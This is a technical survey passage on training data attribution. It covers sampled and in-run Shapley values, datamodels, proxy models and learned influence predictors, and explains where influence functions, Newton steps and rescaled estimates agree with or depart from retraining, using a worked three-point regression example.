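Computing the Shapley value exactly takes 2ⁿ trainings, so people estimate it by Monte Carlo sampling. The most common version adds the examples to the training set one at a time in a random order, retraining after each addition. Each example's score is the drop in loss after it is added. An example's Shapley value is its average score over all possible orders, so averaging over a random sample of orders gives an estimate.

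In the three-point example, adding the points in the order (3, 6), (2, 2), (1, 1) leaves the loss at 16, then lowers it to 7.67 and then to 6.61. For this order, the points get 0, 8.33 and 1.06. With two identical examples, the one added first gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each is added first in half of the orders, so each averages 1.

Going through one order takes n trainings, as many as leaving out each example once, and a good estimate requires many orders. Deng and colleagues put the total at about n² log n trainings to keep the combined error over all n values below a fixed limit. A variant called Truncated Monte Carlo stops going through an order once the utility is close to that of the full data, and counts the remaining examples' contributions in that order as zero. This saves many trainings but biases the estimate.

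By the same standard, estimating all the Banzhaf values takes about n log n trainings, because the subset-difference method works for them and uses every trained model to estimate every example's value. The number of trainings still grows with n. It doesn't in Feldman and Zhang's bound, because that bound limits the error for each example separately.

Estimating the Shapley value by sampling is much more practical when there are few contributors. If 20 publishers supply the data and each counts as one contributor, each sampled order requires 20 training runs, so 100 orders require 2,000. Deng and colleagues therefore consider the method most promising for valuing whole data sources or copyright owners.

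### In-run Shapley values

Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, avoid retraining by changing the utility, which is usually the result of a complete training run on S. For each step of a single run, they consider how much the query's loss would have fallen if only the members of S in the batch had contributed to that step. The new utility is the sum of these falls. Because Shapley values are additive, an example's value for the run is the sum of its values for the separate steps.

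A single step changes the parameters only slightly, so the slope of the loss gives a good approximation. With learning rate η and query q, example i in the batch gets

η ∇L(q; θₜ) · ∇L(zᵢ; θₜ)

for step t. This is positive when a step that lowers the example's loss also lowers the query's. On this approximation, the effects of the examples in a batch simply add up, so the Shapley value requires no averaging over subsets.

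A more accurate version includes the curvature of the query's loss. Write H for the Hessian of the query's loss and g for the gradients of the training examples. The extra term is

−(η²/2) gᵢᵀ H Σⱼ gⱼ

where the sum covers the batch. If the batch contains many similar examples, this term is usually large and lowers the value of each. In tests on GPT-2, the simpler approximation generally predicted the change in loss in one step to within 10%, and the version with curvature to within 4%.

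The first gradient step for the three-point line changed θ from 0 to 0.46. For the query (4, 4), the simple formula gives values of 0.64 for (1, 1), 2.56 for (2, 2) and 11.52 for (3, 6). These add up to 14.72, but the query's loss fell by 11.33. With the curvature term, the values become 0.49, 1.97 and 8.87, and their sum matches the fall in loss exactly because this loss is quadratic.

The example also shows how much the new target differs from the old one. The point (3, 6) gets by far the largest positive value in the first step, although removing it from the full data improves the final prediction. The point pulls the line upwards, which improves the prediction until θ passes 1 and worsens it afterwards. Training reaches its minimum at θ = 1.643, but the simple formula still adds 0.26, 1.06 and −1.32 to the three values with each further step. The totals therefore depend on how long training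 continues, even after the model has stopped changing.

Wang and colleagues saw a similar reversal in GPT-2. For a query about mathematics, general web text had a positive value in the first few steps, but the value soon turned negative. They consider this sensitivity to the stage of training an advantage of the method. However, the method calculates the values at each step from the parameters that the actual run had reached, so they leave out how removing an example from one step would have changed all the later ones.

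The simple version adds almost no time to ordinary training, while the version with curvature roughly doubles the training time. The program saves time by never building the gradients themselves. In a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, each example's gradient is the product of two short vectors that ordinary training already computes, so the dot product of two gradients is the product of two short dot products.

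The queries must be available before training starts, unless someone saves parameters during the run and approximates the values afterwards. The formulas also assume plain gradient descent, but most language models are trained with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each parameter's step according to its past gradients. Wang and colleagues used the gradient descent formulas as a substitute, and *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) develops a version for Adam.

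### Datamodels

Comparing averages treats the changing presence of all the other examples as noise. A regression can account for it instead. Ilyas and colleagues proposed this in 2022 under the name datamodels: simple functions that predict a query's value from the list of examples in the training set. Deng and colleagues describe the usual linear form, which is

predicted value for S = β₀ + (sum of βᵢ over the examples i in S)

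To fit it, one trains K models on random subsets, often of equal size, and records the value of the query for each model. The coefficients minimize the average squared error of the predictions plus a penalty proportional to Σ|βᵢ|. If the query is a loss, a negative coefficient means that the example helped.

The penalty matters because each training example has its own coefficient, and there are often fewer models than training examples. Without the penalty, many different sets of coefficients could fit the results perfectly. The penalty favours solutions in which most coefficients are zero, which is reasonable if only a few examples matter for each query. For a closely related regression, Deng and colleagues report a proof that about k log n models are enough when only k of the n examples have any effect. In practice the number is often much larger, and Park and colleagues put it at tens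 or even hundreds of thousands of models.

The linear form assumes that the effects of training examples add up. If the subsets are random halves, the regression has no penalty and the number of trained models is unlimited, the coefficients agree with the subset differences. For the two identical examples, each coefficient is −1 and β₀ is 2.5. The table compares the predictions with the actual losses.

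| Copies in the training set | Actual loss | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2.5 |
| One | 1 | 1.5 |
| Both | 1 | 0.5 |

The datamodel divides the credit equally, as the Shapley value does, but it predicts that deleting one of the two copies would raise the loss by 1, although the true effect is zero. More training runs would not correct this, because no linear function fits all the cases.

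A datamodel can also use larger units than single examples. For example, RegMix predicts performance from each source's share of the training data, which leaves far fewer coefficients to fit.

### Smaller and simpler models

Another way to reduce the compute is to make each run smaller. Feldman and Zhang trained a network once on all of CIFAR-100 and then, for each random subset, retrained only its last layer. This made training 720 times faster, but it missed almost all of the memorized images. With full retraining, they found 18,099 training images that each had a large effect on the model's accuracy on that same image, a sign that the model had memorized it. They found only 38 when they retrained just the last layer. The earlier layers had already learned from every image, including the ones that each subset was supposed to leave out.

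A nearest-neighbour classifier on top of a network's features has the same weakness if the network has trained on the examples, but its Shapley values have an exact formula. Deng and colleagues compute them by sorting the examples by distance from the query and working inwards from the farthest. Suppose the classifier copies the label of the nearest example, and three examples, from nearest to farthest, have a right, a wrong and a right label. Their Shapley values are 5/6, −1/6 and 1/3. Their leave-one-out effects are 1, 0 and 0, which don't reflect that the farthest example would supply the right label if the other two were removed.

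A proxy model is a smaller model used in place of the one being studied. It saves compute without freezing any layers, but the results are useful only if data affects small and large models in similar ways. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested this by training language models of different sizes on ten data sets and comparing their losses on six test sets. The largest model had 760 million parameters. Models with 57 million parameters, trained with 175 times less compute, generally responded to the choice of data much as the largest did, even on some tasks where the small models did no better than guessing. Models trained with 370 times less compute agreed poorly with the largest on two of the six test sets, both of which contain factual questions.

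That experiment compared whole data sets. To study individual examples, Khaddaj and colleagues computed influence scores for image classifiers with TRAK, a gradient-based method. They checked how well the scores from small models predicted the results of retraining the largest one. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the LDS was 0.21 with scores from the largest model and still 0.19 with scores from models 1,000 times smaller.

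The small drop is encouraging, but the scores were not very accurate at any size. Errors in the estimator could hide real differences between small and large models, and Khaddaj and colleagues note that better estimators might be more sensitive to size. For language models, they tested individual scores only indirectly, by using them to choose training data for the 760-million-parameter model. The benefit held until the proxy used about a quarter of the full model's compute, a much smaller reduction than for images.

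The training settings matter too. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) ranked 23 data sets with small language models and compared the rankings with those from larger models. They tuned the larger models' settings separately for each data set, as a developer would. At the usual learning rates, the rank correlation was below 0.75, and a slight change in the learning rate could reverse the order of two data sets. When they trained the small models at learning rates below 0.0001, the correlation rose above 0.92.

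Their explanation is that a very small step changes the loss almost entirely through the loss's slope, and that data sets tend to rank the same way by this effect across model sizes. With larger steps, curvature also affects the loss and can reverse the order. They too compared whole data sets, so the result doesn't show that low learning rates make the influence of single examples transfer between model sizes.

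### Learning to predict influence

The methods so far score only the examples and queries they have been run on. A learned predictor is trained on measured effects, so it can estimate the influence of new examples from their content. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025) describes one such system, MATES, in which a small model learns to predict influence measured on a language model during its training. The small model then selects the data for the next stage, and it keeps learning as the language model comes to benefit from different data.

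*Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents AirRep, a method that learns directly from retraining on subsets. Sun and colleagues drew 10,000 subsets of 1,000 texts each, fine-tuned a language model with half a billion parameters on each subset, and recorded each model's losses on a large set of queries. They then trained an encoder, a network of about 30 million parameters that turns a text into a list of 384 numbers, to predict which of two subsets had led to the lower loss on a given query. They excluded pairs with nearly equal losses, because their order could be due to the random seed.

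AirRep scores a subset by taking the dot product of the query's numbers with those of each training text and combining the results in a weighted average. Texts with larger dot products, positive or negative, get more weight. Each text's weight depends on the others in the subset, so the effects do not simply add up.

The table shows the LDS on four data sets that were not used to train AirRep. LoGra is an influence function with compressed gradients, and GTE-Small is the general-purpose text encoder that AirRep's training started from.

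| Method | Numbers stored per text | FLAN | Alpaca | Tulu | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTE-Small | 384 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| LoGra | 18,432 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| AirRep | 384 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.46 |

AirRep is about as accurate as LoGra on two of the data sets and much more accurate on the other two. It also processes texts about 80 times faster and needs about a fiftieth of the storage. Much of its lead in accuracy comes from the weighted average. With a plain average, its mean LDS over the four data sets falls from 0.26 to 0.20, compared with 0.18 for LoGra. The same encoder also worked for language models with up to 7 billion parameters, with results comparable to those of the best gradient-based methods.

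These speeds leave out the 10,000 fine-tuning runs. Sun and colleagues calculated that a newly trained AirRep would catch up with LoGra in total computing time after scoring about 475,000 texts, when both have used 5.6 GPU-hours. With 24 GPU-hours, AirRep could score more than 100 million texts and LoGra about 2 million.

That calculation used a smaller version of AirRep, trained on about 100,000 examples instead of 10 million and only as accurate as a LoGra with 1,152 numbers per text. The version in the table would take much longer to catch up if someone had to train it first, so AirRep makes most sense for people who can reuse the existing encoder. Sun and colleagues tested it only on fine-tuning. It is still unknown whether it could predict the influence of the data used to train a language model from scratch.

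## Influence functions: a first-order estimate from the trained model

An influence function estimates the leave-one-out effect of a training example without retraining the model. It gives the rate at which the trained parameters would start to change if the example's weight were reduced slightly. The estimate assumes that this rate stays constant until the weight reaches zero.

### Deriving the formula

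The derivation treats the trained parameters as a function θ(w) of the data weights, and each step needs an assumption. Koh and Liang give one version. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) derives the same formula from the implicit function theorem, which gives conditions under which the solution of an equation changes smoothly with the equation.

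1. **Write down the condition for an optimum.** If the losses are differentiable and training has reached the minimum of the weighted total loss, the weighted gradients cancel: Σⱼ wⱼ ∇L(zⱼ; θ(w)) = 0.
2. **Differentiate this condition with respect to wᵢ.** The weight multiplies the gradient of example i, and it also shifts θ(w), which changes every gradient. With all weights at 1, the result is ∇L(zᵢ; θ) + H dθ/dwᵢ = 0, where H is the Hessian of the total loss. This step assumes that the losses have second derivatives.
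3. **Solve for the change in the parameters.** This gives dθ/dwᵢ = −H⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ; θ). The Hessian must be invertible, and the classical theory assumes that it is positive definite, which means that the loss curves upwards in every direction.
4. **Extend the slope to a full removal.** Removing the example changes its weight by −1, so θ₋ᵢ − θ ≈ H⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ; θ). This assumes that the slope stays nearly constant as the weight falls from 1 to 0.
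5. **Apply the chain rule to the query.** Multiplying by the query's gradient gives the estimate below, which assumes that the query's loss is nearly a straight line over the distance the parameters move.

L(q; θ₋ᵢ) − L(q; θ) ≈ ∇L(q; θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ; θ)

As with the exact effect, a positive value means that the example helped.

The training example's gradient tends to be large when the model fits the example badly. The inverse Hessian accounts for how much a change in the parameters would raise the loss on the other examples. Koh and Liang tested the effect of leaving it out, using a classifier that separates handwritten 1s from 7s. Every training image with the same label as the test image then appeared helpful, because pixel values are never negative, although many of these images were harmful.

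Building and inverting the Hessian H takes about as many operations as in linear regression. Each query then takes one multiplication of H⁻¹ by the query's gradient, plus one dot product per training example. Even one inversion is infeasible for large networks, so estimators replace the Hessian with a simpler approximation.

The differentiability assumption can fail even for simple models. A linear support vector machine is a classifier whose loss is zero for points safely on the correct side of the boundary and rises in a straight line for the others, with a corner where the two parts meet. The second derivative is zero on both sides of the corner, so it doesn't show how close a point is to the corner. Koh and Liang found that the formula greatly overestimated the effects of removing points from this model. They then kept the trained model but used a smoothed version of the loss in the formula,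 and the new estimates had a Pearson correlation of 0.95 with the results of retraining.

### The three-point line

At θ = 23/14, the gradients of the three losses are 1.286 for (1, 1), 5.143 for (2, 2) and −6.429 for (3, 6). Dividing each gradient by the Hessian, which is 28, gives the first-order change in θ.

| Removed | Leverage | First-order change in θ | Exact change in θ | Share of exact change |
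|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.07 | +0.046 | +0.049 | 93% |
| (2, 2) | 0.29 | +0.184 | +0.257 | 71% |
| (3, 6) | 0.64 | −0.230 | −0.643 | 36% |

The estimates have the right signs and the right order, but all are too small. The last column is one minus the leverage, and this holds for any linear regression fitted by least squares. By Cook's identity, the exact change is −A⁻¹xᵢeᵢ / (1 − hᵢ), while H⁻¹∇L(zᵢ; θ) works out to −A⁻¹xᵢeᵢ. Therefore

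exact change = first-order change / (1 − hᵢ)

and the estimate is worst for the points with the highest leverage.

This happens because an example contributes to the curvature as well as to the gradient. The point (3, 6) contributes 18 of the Hessian's total of 28. Lowering its weight therefore reduces the curvature, and each further reduction of the same size changes θ more than the last. Lowering the weight from 1 to 0.9 changes θ by −0.025, close to the first-order estimate of −0.023. Lowering it to 0.5 changes θ by −0.169, compared with an estimate of −0.115. When the weight reaches 0, θ is changing almost eight times as fast per unit of weight as it was at a weight of 1.

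In least squares, the leverages of the n examples add up to the number of parameters, d, so their average is d/n. With 100 parameters and 50,000 examples, the average leverage is 0.002, and the correction is negligible for most single removals. With 100 parameters and 200 examples, the average is 0.5, and a typical estimate is about half the exact change.

### Adding up a group

The first-order estimate for a group is the sum of the estimates for its members, because the same inverse Hessian multiplies every gradient. For (2, 2) and (3, 6) together, the sum is −0.046, but the exact change is −0.643, fourteen times as large. The two gradients have opposite signs and nearly cancel, leaving a small combined gradient. The estimate divides this by the full curvature of 28, but the two points supply 26 of those units, so the exact calculation divides it by the 2 that remain from (1, 1).

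The gradients of all the examples add up to zero at the optimum, so the estimate for removing a group is always minus the estimate for removing everything else. The estimate for removing these two points is −0.046 because the estimate for removing (1, 1) is +0.046. The formula predicts no change from removing the whole data set.

Duplicates show how the error grows with the size of the group removed. In least squares, if an example has leverage h and the data contains m copies of it, removing all m copies changes the parameters by 1/(1 − mh) times the first-order estimate. With h = 0.01, the estimate is nearly exact for one copy, but the true change is twice the estimate for 50 copies and ten times the estimate for 90.

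Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested how much this matters on real data. They trained regularized logistic regressions on five data sets, including spam emails, hospital records and handwritten digits. From each data set they removed 1,700 groups, each with 0.25% to 25% of the training examples. They chose most of the groups because their effects would be hard to estimate, such as groups of examples with similar features or gradients, or those with the largest estimated influence on a test item.

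The sizes of the estimates were often badly wrong and usually too small. The rankings were much more accurate, with Spearman correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 between estimated and actual effects. The correlations were also high for groups that arose naturally. When Koh and colleagues grouped sentence pairs by the crowdworker who had written them, the correlations ranged from 0.77 to 0.86 across genres.

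They also proved that good rankings are not guaranteed. The true effect exceeds the estimate by a large factor when few of the remaining examples constrain the model in the same direction as the removed ones, and this factor can differ between groups. On artificial data, they constructed groups whose estimated effects had little correlation with a much more accurate approximation, and some estimates had the wrong sign. The estimated change in θ can't have the wrong sign in the three-point example, because with one parameter the lost curvature can only make the true change larger. With several parameters, the lost curvature can also alter the direction of the change.

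### Newton steps

The more accurate approximation was a Newton step. It fits a quadratic to the loss of the remaining examples at the current parameters and jumps to the minimum of that quadratic. For a removed group T, the change in the parameters is

H₋ₜ⁻¹ Σ ∇L(zᵢ; θ), summed over the examples i in T

where H₋ₜ is the Hessian without the group's contribution. The only difference from the influence function is which Hessian it inverts. For (2, 2) and (3, 6) the gradients add up to −1.286 and the remaining Hessian is 2, which gives −0.643, the exact answer. A Newton step is exact whenever the loss is quadratic. For logistic regression the curvature changes as the parameters move, so some error remains, but Koh and colleagues found it strikingly small on most of their data sets.

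The drawback is that Newton steps require inverting a separate Hessian for each group, so 1,700 groups need 1,700 inversions, while an influence function needs only one for all of them. Koh and colleagues left the handwritten digits out of their Newton comparison because of the computation involved, even though that model is tiny compared with neural networks. A group's estimate is also no longer the sum of its examples' estimates, so finding the most influential group is harder than picking the examples with the highest scores.

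### Rescaled influence functions

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, take a middle course. They compute a Newton step for each example on its own and add up the results. For logistic regression this amounts to dividing each first-order estimate by 1 − hᵢ, with the leverage defined as

hᵢ = ŷᵢ(1 − ŷᵢ) xᵢᵀH⁻¹xᵢ

where ŷᵢ is the predicted probability. The original inverse Hessian is enough, and the extra running time in their experiments was negligible.

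Rubinstein and Hopkins compared the two estimators on logistic regressions trained on features of images, text and sounds, removing between 0.1% and 5% of the examples. One model had nearly as many parameters as training examples, and another had more parameters than examples. The rescaled estimates were mostly close to the results of retraining, while the ordinary ones were usually too small. When they reduced the number of reviews in a film review dataset but kept 512 features, the ordinary estimates became steadily worse, while the rescaled ones stayed accurate down to smaller sets.

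These results suggest why Koh and colleagues saw good rankings. If most examples have similar leverage, the correction multiplies every estimate by about the same number, which leaves the order unchanged. But on a data set of cat and dog photographs, the relation between estimated and actual effects depended on how the groups had been chosen, and the ordinary estimates ranked the groups wrongly, while the rescaled estimates ranked them well.

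Rescaling corrects for each example's own curvature, but not for the combined curvature of a group. For (2, 2) and (3, 6) together, it moves the estimate from −0.046 to −0.386, still well short of the actual change of −0.643.

Removing a random 20% of a large data set removes about 20% of the curvature in every direction, so the Newton step is about 1/0.8, or 1.25, times as large as one calculated with the full Hessian. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, therefore correct the rescaled estimate for large random groups by multiplying it by n/(n − k), where k is the number of examples removed. In tests on artificial data and film reviews, this second rescaling made the estimate about as accurate as a Newton step and substantially more accurate than single rescaling. The correction relies on the group resembling the rest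 of the data. It overshoots for the last two of the three points, where the factor is 3 and turns −0.386 into −1.16.

### Second-order terms

A different way to improve the estimate is to keep another term of the Taylor series in the data weights. For least squares with one parameter, the factor missing from the first-order estimate is

1/(1 − h) = 1 + h + h² + …

where h is the total leverage of the removed examples. The first-order estimate keeps only the 1, and a second-order estimate also keeps h. For (3, 6) this improves the estimate from −0.230 to −0.377. For (2, 2) and (3, 6) together h is 0.93, the series converges slowly, and the estimate only improves from −0.046 to −0.089.

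Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, derived a second-order formula for the influence of a group of training examples in models with any number of parameters. As the group's weights fall, they raise the weights of the remaining examples to keep the total weight constant. This multiplies even the first-order part by 1/(1 − p), or equivalently n/(n − k), where p is the share of the data removed. The second-order part depends on the group's average Hessian and reuses the original inverse Hessian, so each group needs an extra matrix-vector calculation but no new inversion.

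The second-order term grows with the square of the share of training data removed, so it matters mainly for large groups. When Basu and colleagues removed half of the MNIST digits from a logistic regression's training set, including this term raised the correlation between the estimates and the results of retraining by more than 55%. For deep networks, neither the first-order nor the second-order version gave good estimates.

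### Interactions within a group

The corrections so far improve the estimated change in the parameters. The formula also treats the query's loss as a straight line, and Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, correct this part instead. Write u for the sum of the members' first-order parameter changes and H_q for the Hessian of the query's loss. Their estimate is

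∇L(q; θ)ᵀ u + ½ uᵀ H_q u

The second term is a sum over pairs of examples. A pair's contribution is positive when both examples move the parameters in similar ways along directions that matter to the query, and negative when they move them in opposite ways. For logistic regression, Heo and colleagues show that examples with similar features generally form positive pairs when their labels agree and negative pairs when their labels differ. The examples in a positive pair are partly redundant, so adding both to the training data lowers the loss by less than the sum of their separate effects.

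They tested the estimate on groups of similar examples, using six combinations of data set and model, with models ranging from logistic regression to ResNet-9. The interaction term improved the rank correlation with retraining in every case, by up to 0.67. Also adding Basu and colleagues' second-order term either made little difference or lowered the correlation substantially.

The term also helps when choosing data, because the examples with the highest individual scores tend to resemble each other. Heo and colleagues selected 5% of a pool of about 270,000 examples for fine-tuning the language model Llama-3.1-8B. Averaged over seven tasks, the model scored 57.3 with the examples that had the highest first-order influence, 63.0 with random examples, and 66.9 with examples chosen by a method that accounts for interactions between them.

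However, correcting only one of the two approximations can make an individual estimate worse. The table shows estimates of how removing (3, 6) changes the loss on each of the two test items.

| Method | Effect on loss at (4, 4) | Effect on loss at (4, 8) |
|---|---|---|
| First-order formula | −4.72 | +2.62 |
| With the query's curvature | −3.88 | +3.47 |
| With the exact change in θ | −13.22 | +7.35 |
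| With both (exact) | −6.61 | +13.96 |

For the query (4, 4), the two errors partly cancel, so the plain formula is more accurate than the formula with either correction alone. For (4, 8), the errors have the same sign, and either correction alone improves the estimate. Koh and colleagues found that their estimates for test loss were not consistently too small when removing the group lowered the loss. The query's curvature also explains this exception, because a loss that curves upwards falls by less than its slope predicts, which counteracts the underestimate of the parameter change.

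A summed effect near zero can mean that no member of the group matters much, or that large effects cancel, as they nearly do for (2, 2) and (3, 6). In *Groups Don't Move as One*, Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) found that, across random groups of the same size, the squared error of the estimate tended to be larger when the members' individual scores varied more.

To correct this, they split the group into two clusters, compute the first-order parameter change for each, and use the curvature of the removed examples to choose a multiplier for each change. In effect, this finds the best approximation to a Newton step that uses only those two directions. They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and, unlike a rank correlation, falls when their scale is wrong. A single multiplier for the whole group improved on the plain sum. Using two clusters raised the median R² further,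 from 0.891 to 0.945 for a logistic regression with 30% of the data removed and from 0.965 to 0.975 for ResNet-9 with 1% removed. These figures compare the estimates with a modified training problem that keeps the model close to its original predictions, so they don't measure how well the method predicts actual retraining.

### Where the estimate is reliable

Regularization makes the first-order estimate more accurate. The usual form adds a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the total loss, which adds λ to every diagonal entry of the Hessian. Removing examples leaves this added curvature in place. In the three-point example without a penalty, removing (3, 6) cuts the Hessian from 28 to 10, and the exact change is 2.8 times the estimate. With λ = 28, the Hessian falls from 56 to 38, and the exact change is 1.5 times the estimate. Koh and colleagues found that stronger regularization reduced the errors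 and improved the correlations on real data. But people choose λ to make good predictions, and that value is often too small to make the estimates accurate.

The 2026 paper by Rubinstein and Hopkins gives the size of the errors for logistic regression with normally distributed features. Earlier bounds on the error of a Newton step depended so heavily on λ that, with realistic regularization, they grew as the data set grew. The new analysis requires good behaviour of the loss only near the Newton step. For a random group of k examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the errors in the parameters are

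- influence function: (k^(3/2) d^(1/2) + k^(1/2) d^(3/2)) / n²
- Newton step: kd / n²

The true change in the parameters is about √(kd)/n in this setting. Dividing each estimate's error by this change gives a relative error of about (k + d)/n for the influence function and √(kd)/n for the Newton step. With a million examples, 400 parameters and 4 removals, these are 0.04% and 0.004%. In the influence function's error, the k/n term comes from the curvature lost by removing the group as a whole, and the d/n term is the average leverage.

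The theory assumes that k and d are both much smaller than √n and is only a rough guide otherwise, but it still matches the experiments fairly well. For the full set of film reviews, which has 40,000 examples and 512 features, it predicts a relative error of around 1% for small removals, and the ordinary estimates were accurate. For one of the spam data sets, which has 4,137 emails and about 3,300 features, it predicts an error of 80%, although regularization reduces this, and the ordinary estimates were clearly too small.

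The influence function therefore estimates the size of an effect well when the loss is smooth and convex, when either the examples far outnumber the parameters or the regularization is strong, and when the removed group is a small share of the data and does not dominate any direction. For larger groups in convex models, it often still ranks them usefully. Neural networks usually have non-convex losses and more parameters than training examples, and Bae and colleagues found that the estimates matched retraining well for logistic regression but poorly for multilayer networks.

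## What influence functions measure when their assumptions fail

The influence function formula needs only gradients and an invertible matrix, so it produces a number even for a network that violates the formula's assumptions. These numbers often disagree with the results of retraining. They may be wrong, or they may measure something else that is still useful.

### Evidence that the estimates are fragile

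Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested influence estimates on networks of increasing size. They began with a tiny network trained on Iris, a data set of flower measurements, because they could invert its exact Hessian. For the test flower with the highest loss, they compared the estimates for the most influential sixth of the training examples with the results of retraining.

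The rank correlation was 0.97 when Basu and colleagues trained the network with weight decay, the usual form of regularization, and 0.51 when they trained it without. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it. Errors in approximating the Hessian can't explain these results, because they computed the Hessian exactly. Deeper networks had sharper curvature, which they suspect made the first-order approximation worse.

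The experiments on image classifiers used the 40 training images with the largest estimated influence on a test image. The table shows the Pearson correlations for networks trained with weight decay, from shallowest to deepest. Each data set has two test images, one with the highest loss and one with the median loss.

| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
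|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.95 | 0.92 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| VGG13 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.24 |

The accuracy of influence estimates depends heavily on the network and the test image, and weight decay does not affect it consistently. For the highest-loss CIFAR-10 image, VGG13's correlation was higher without weight decay (0.79) than with it. The small convolutional network, which is similar to the one on which Koh and Liang had reported good results, had much lower correlations when Basu and colleagues tested training images with low estimated influence instead of those with the highest.

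On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, Basu and colleagues found correlations below 0.15 for both test images they tried. However, the retraining results were themselves unreliable. Each retraining continued from the trained parameters for two more passes through the data. Running two extra passes without removing any images lowered the loss on one test image by 0.68 and raised it on the other by 0.07. Removing one of the 1.2 million images probably changes the loss much less than the extra passes did.

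### Five differences from retraining

Bae and colleagues replied by dividing the gap between retraining and the influence estimate into five parts. They started from ordinary retraining and changed one thing at a time until they arrived at the estimate.

1. **Warm start.** Ordinary retraining begins again from the initial parameters, which is a cold start. An influence function describes small movements around the trained parameters θˢ, so it is closer to a warm start, which continues training from θˢ without the example.
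2. **Proximity.** Damping adds a positive constant λ to the diagonal of the Hessian so that it can be inverted. This has the same effect as adding a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖² to the loss, which keeps the new parameters close to the trained ones. Weight decay, by contrast, pulls parameters towards zero and is part of the original training.
3. **Non-convergence.** Training usually stops before it reaches a minimum. Continuing it without an example changes the parameters partly because the example is gone and partly because training has gone on for longer. The influence function leaves out the second effect.
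4. **Linearization.** The influence function extends the slope at the current data weights in a straight line.
5. **Solver.** For a large network, an iterative algorithm only approximates the product of the inverse Hessian and a gradient.

Bae and colleagues call the first three parts gaps and the last two errors. Each gap replaces one well-defined quantity with another, and one could compute either by training with the right objective. The errors, which come from linearization and the solver, make the estimate less accurate without changing the quantity being estimated.

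The warm-start gap exists because a network's loss has many minima, and the starting point affects which one training reaches. Suppose a model predicts ax₁ + bx₂ and has two training examples, A with input (1, 0) and B with input (0, 1), both with target 1. Gradient descent on the squared error from a = b = 0 ends at a = b = 1, where both losses are zero. Without B, a cold start ends at a = 1 and b = 0, because the loss on A doesn't depend on b. A warm start stays at a = b = 1, because the loss on A is already zero. Removing B therefore raises the loss on B by 1 with a cold start and leaves it unchanged with a warm start. The influence function also predicts no change, because the gradient of B's loss is zero at the trained parameters.

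### The proximal Bregman response function

After the first three changes, the target is what Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. For the removal of an example z, it gives the parameters θ that minimize

Σᵢ Dᵢ(θ, θˢ) − L(z; θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

The sum covers all the training examples, including z. Write fᵢ(θ) for the model's output on example i, and ℓᵢ for the loss as a function of that output. Then Dᵢ is the Bregman divergence

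Dᵢ(θ, θˢ) = ℓᵢ(fᵢ(θ)) − ℓᵢ(fᵢ(θˢ)) − ∇ℓᵢ(fᵢ(θˢ)) · (fᵢ(θ) − fᵢ(θˢ))

For squared error, this is the squared difference between the new and old predictions. The first term of the PBRF therefore penalizes changes to predictions on the training data, which has the same effect as replacing the training labels with the trained model's predictions. The second term rewards a higher loss on z, which counteracts what the model learned from z. The third term is the proximity penalty.

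Without the second term, the minimum is at θˢ, even if training stopped early, so any movement away from θˢ must come from removing z. The damped influence function is the first-order approximation to this movement if it uses the Gauss–Newton matrix, a common substitute for the Hessian.

To see how the target changes, suppose we stop training the three-point line after two steps of gradient descent, at θ = 0.791, and then remove (3, 6). The table uses a damping of 10 and a solver that closes 38% of the remaining distance to its answer at each step.

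| Quantity | Change in θ |
|---|---|
| Warm start, trained to the minimum | +0.209 |
| With the proximity penalty | +0.104 |
| PBRF | −1.088 |
| Linearized PBRF | −0.573 |
| Linearized PBRF after five solver steps | −0.520 |

Removing (3, 6) from the finished fit lowers θ by 0.643, but the warm start raises θ from 0.791 to 1, because training continues on the two remaining points, which lie on y = x. The PBRF leaves out this continued training and correctly lowers θ. The drop is larger than 0.643 because the unfinished line misses (3, 6) by 3.63, compared with 1.07 for the finished one. There is no warm-start gap, because this loss has only one minimum. The linearization error is large because (3, 6), one of only three points, supplies most of the curvature.

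### How large the gaps and errors are

In real networks with thousands of training examples, linearization matters much less. Bae and colleagues tested a range of models by removing 20 random training examples, one at a time. For each part of the difference, they measured how far the model's outputs on the training data moved on average.

| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearization | Solver |
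|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, cancer records | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Multilayer perceptron, FashionMNIST | 2.97 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.43 | 4.06 | 4.94 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Small language model, Penn Treebank | 57.93 | 30.76 | 61.68 | 5.00 | 3.32 |

A multilayer perceptron is a network in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer, and FashionMNIST is a set of small clothing images. The three gaps are much larger than the linearization and solver errors in all the networks, including the language model, a two-layer transformer trained on newspaper text, which has the largest errors of both kinds.

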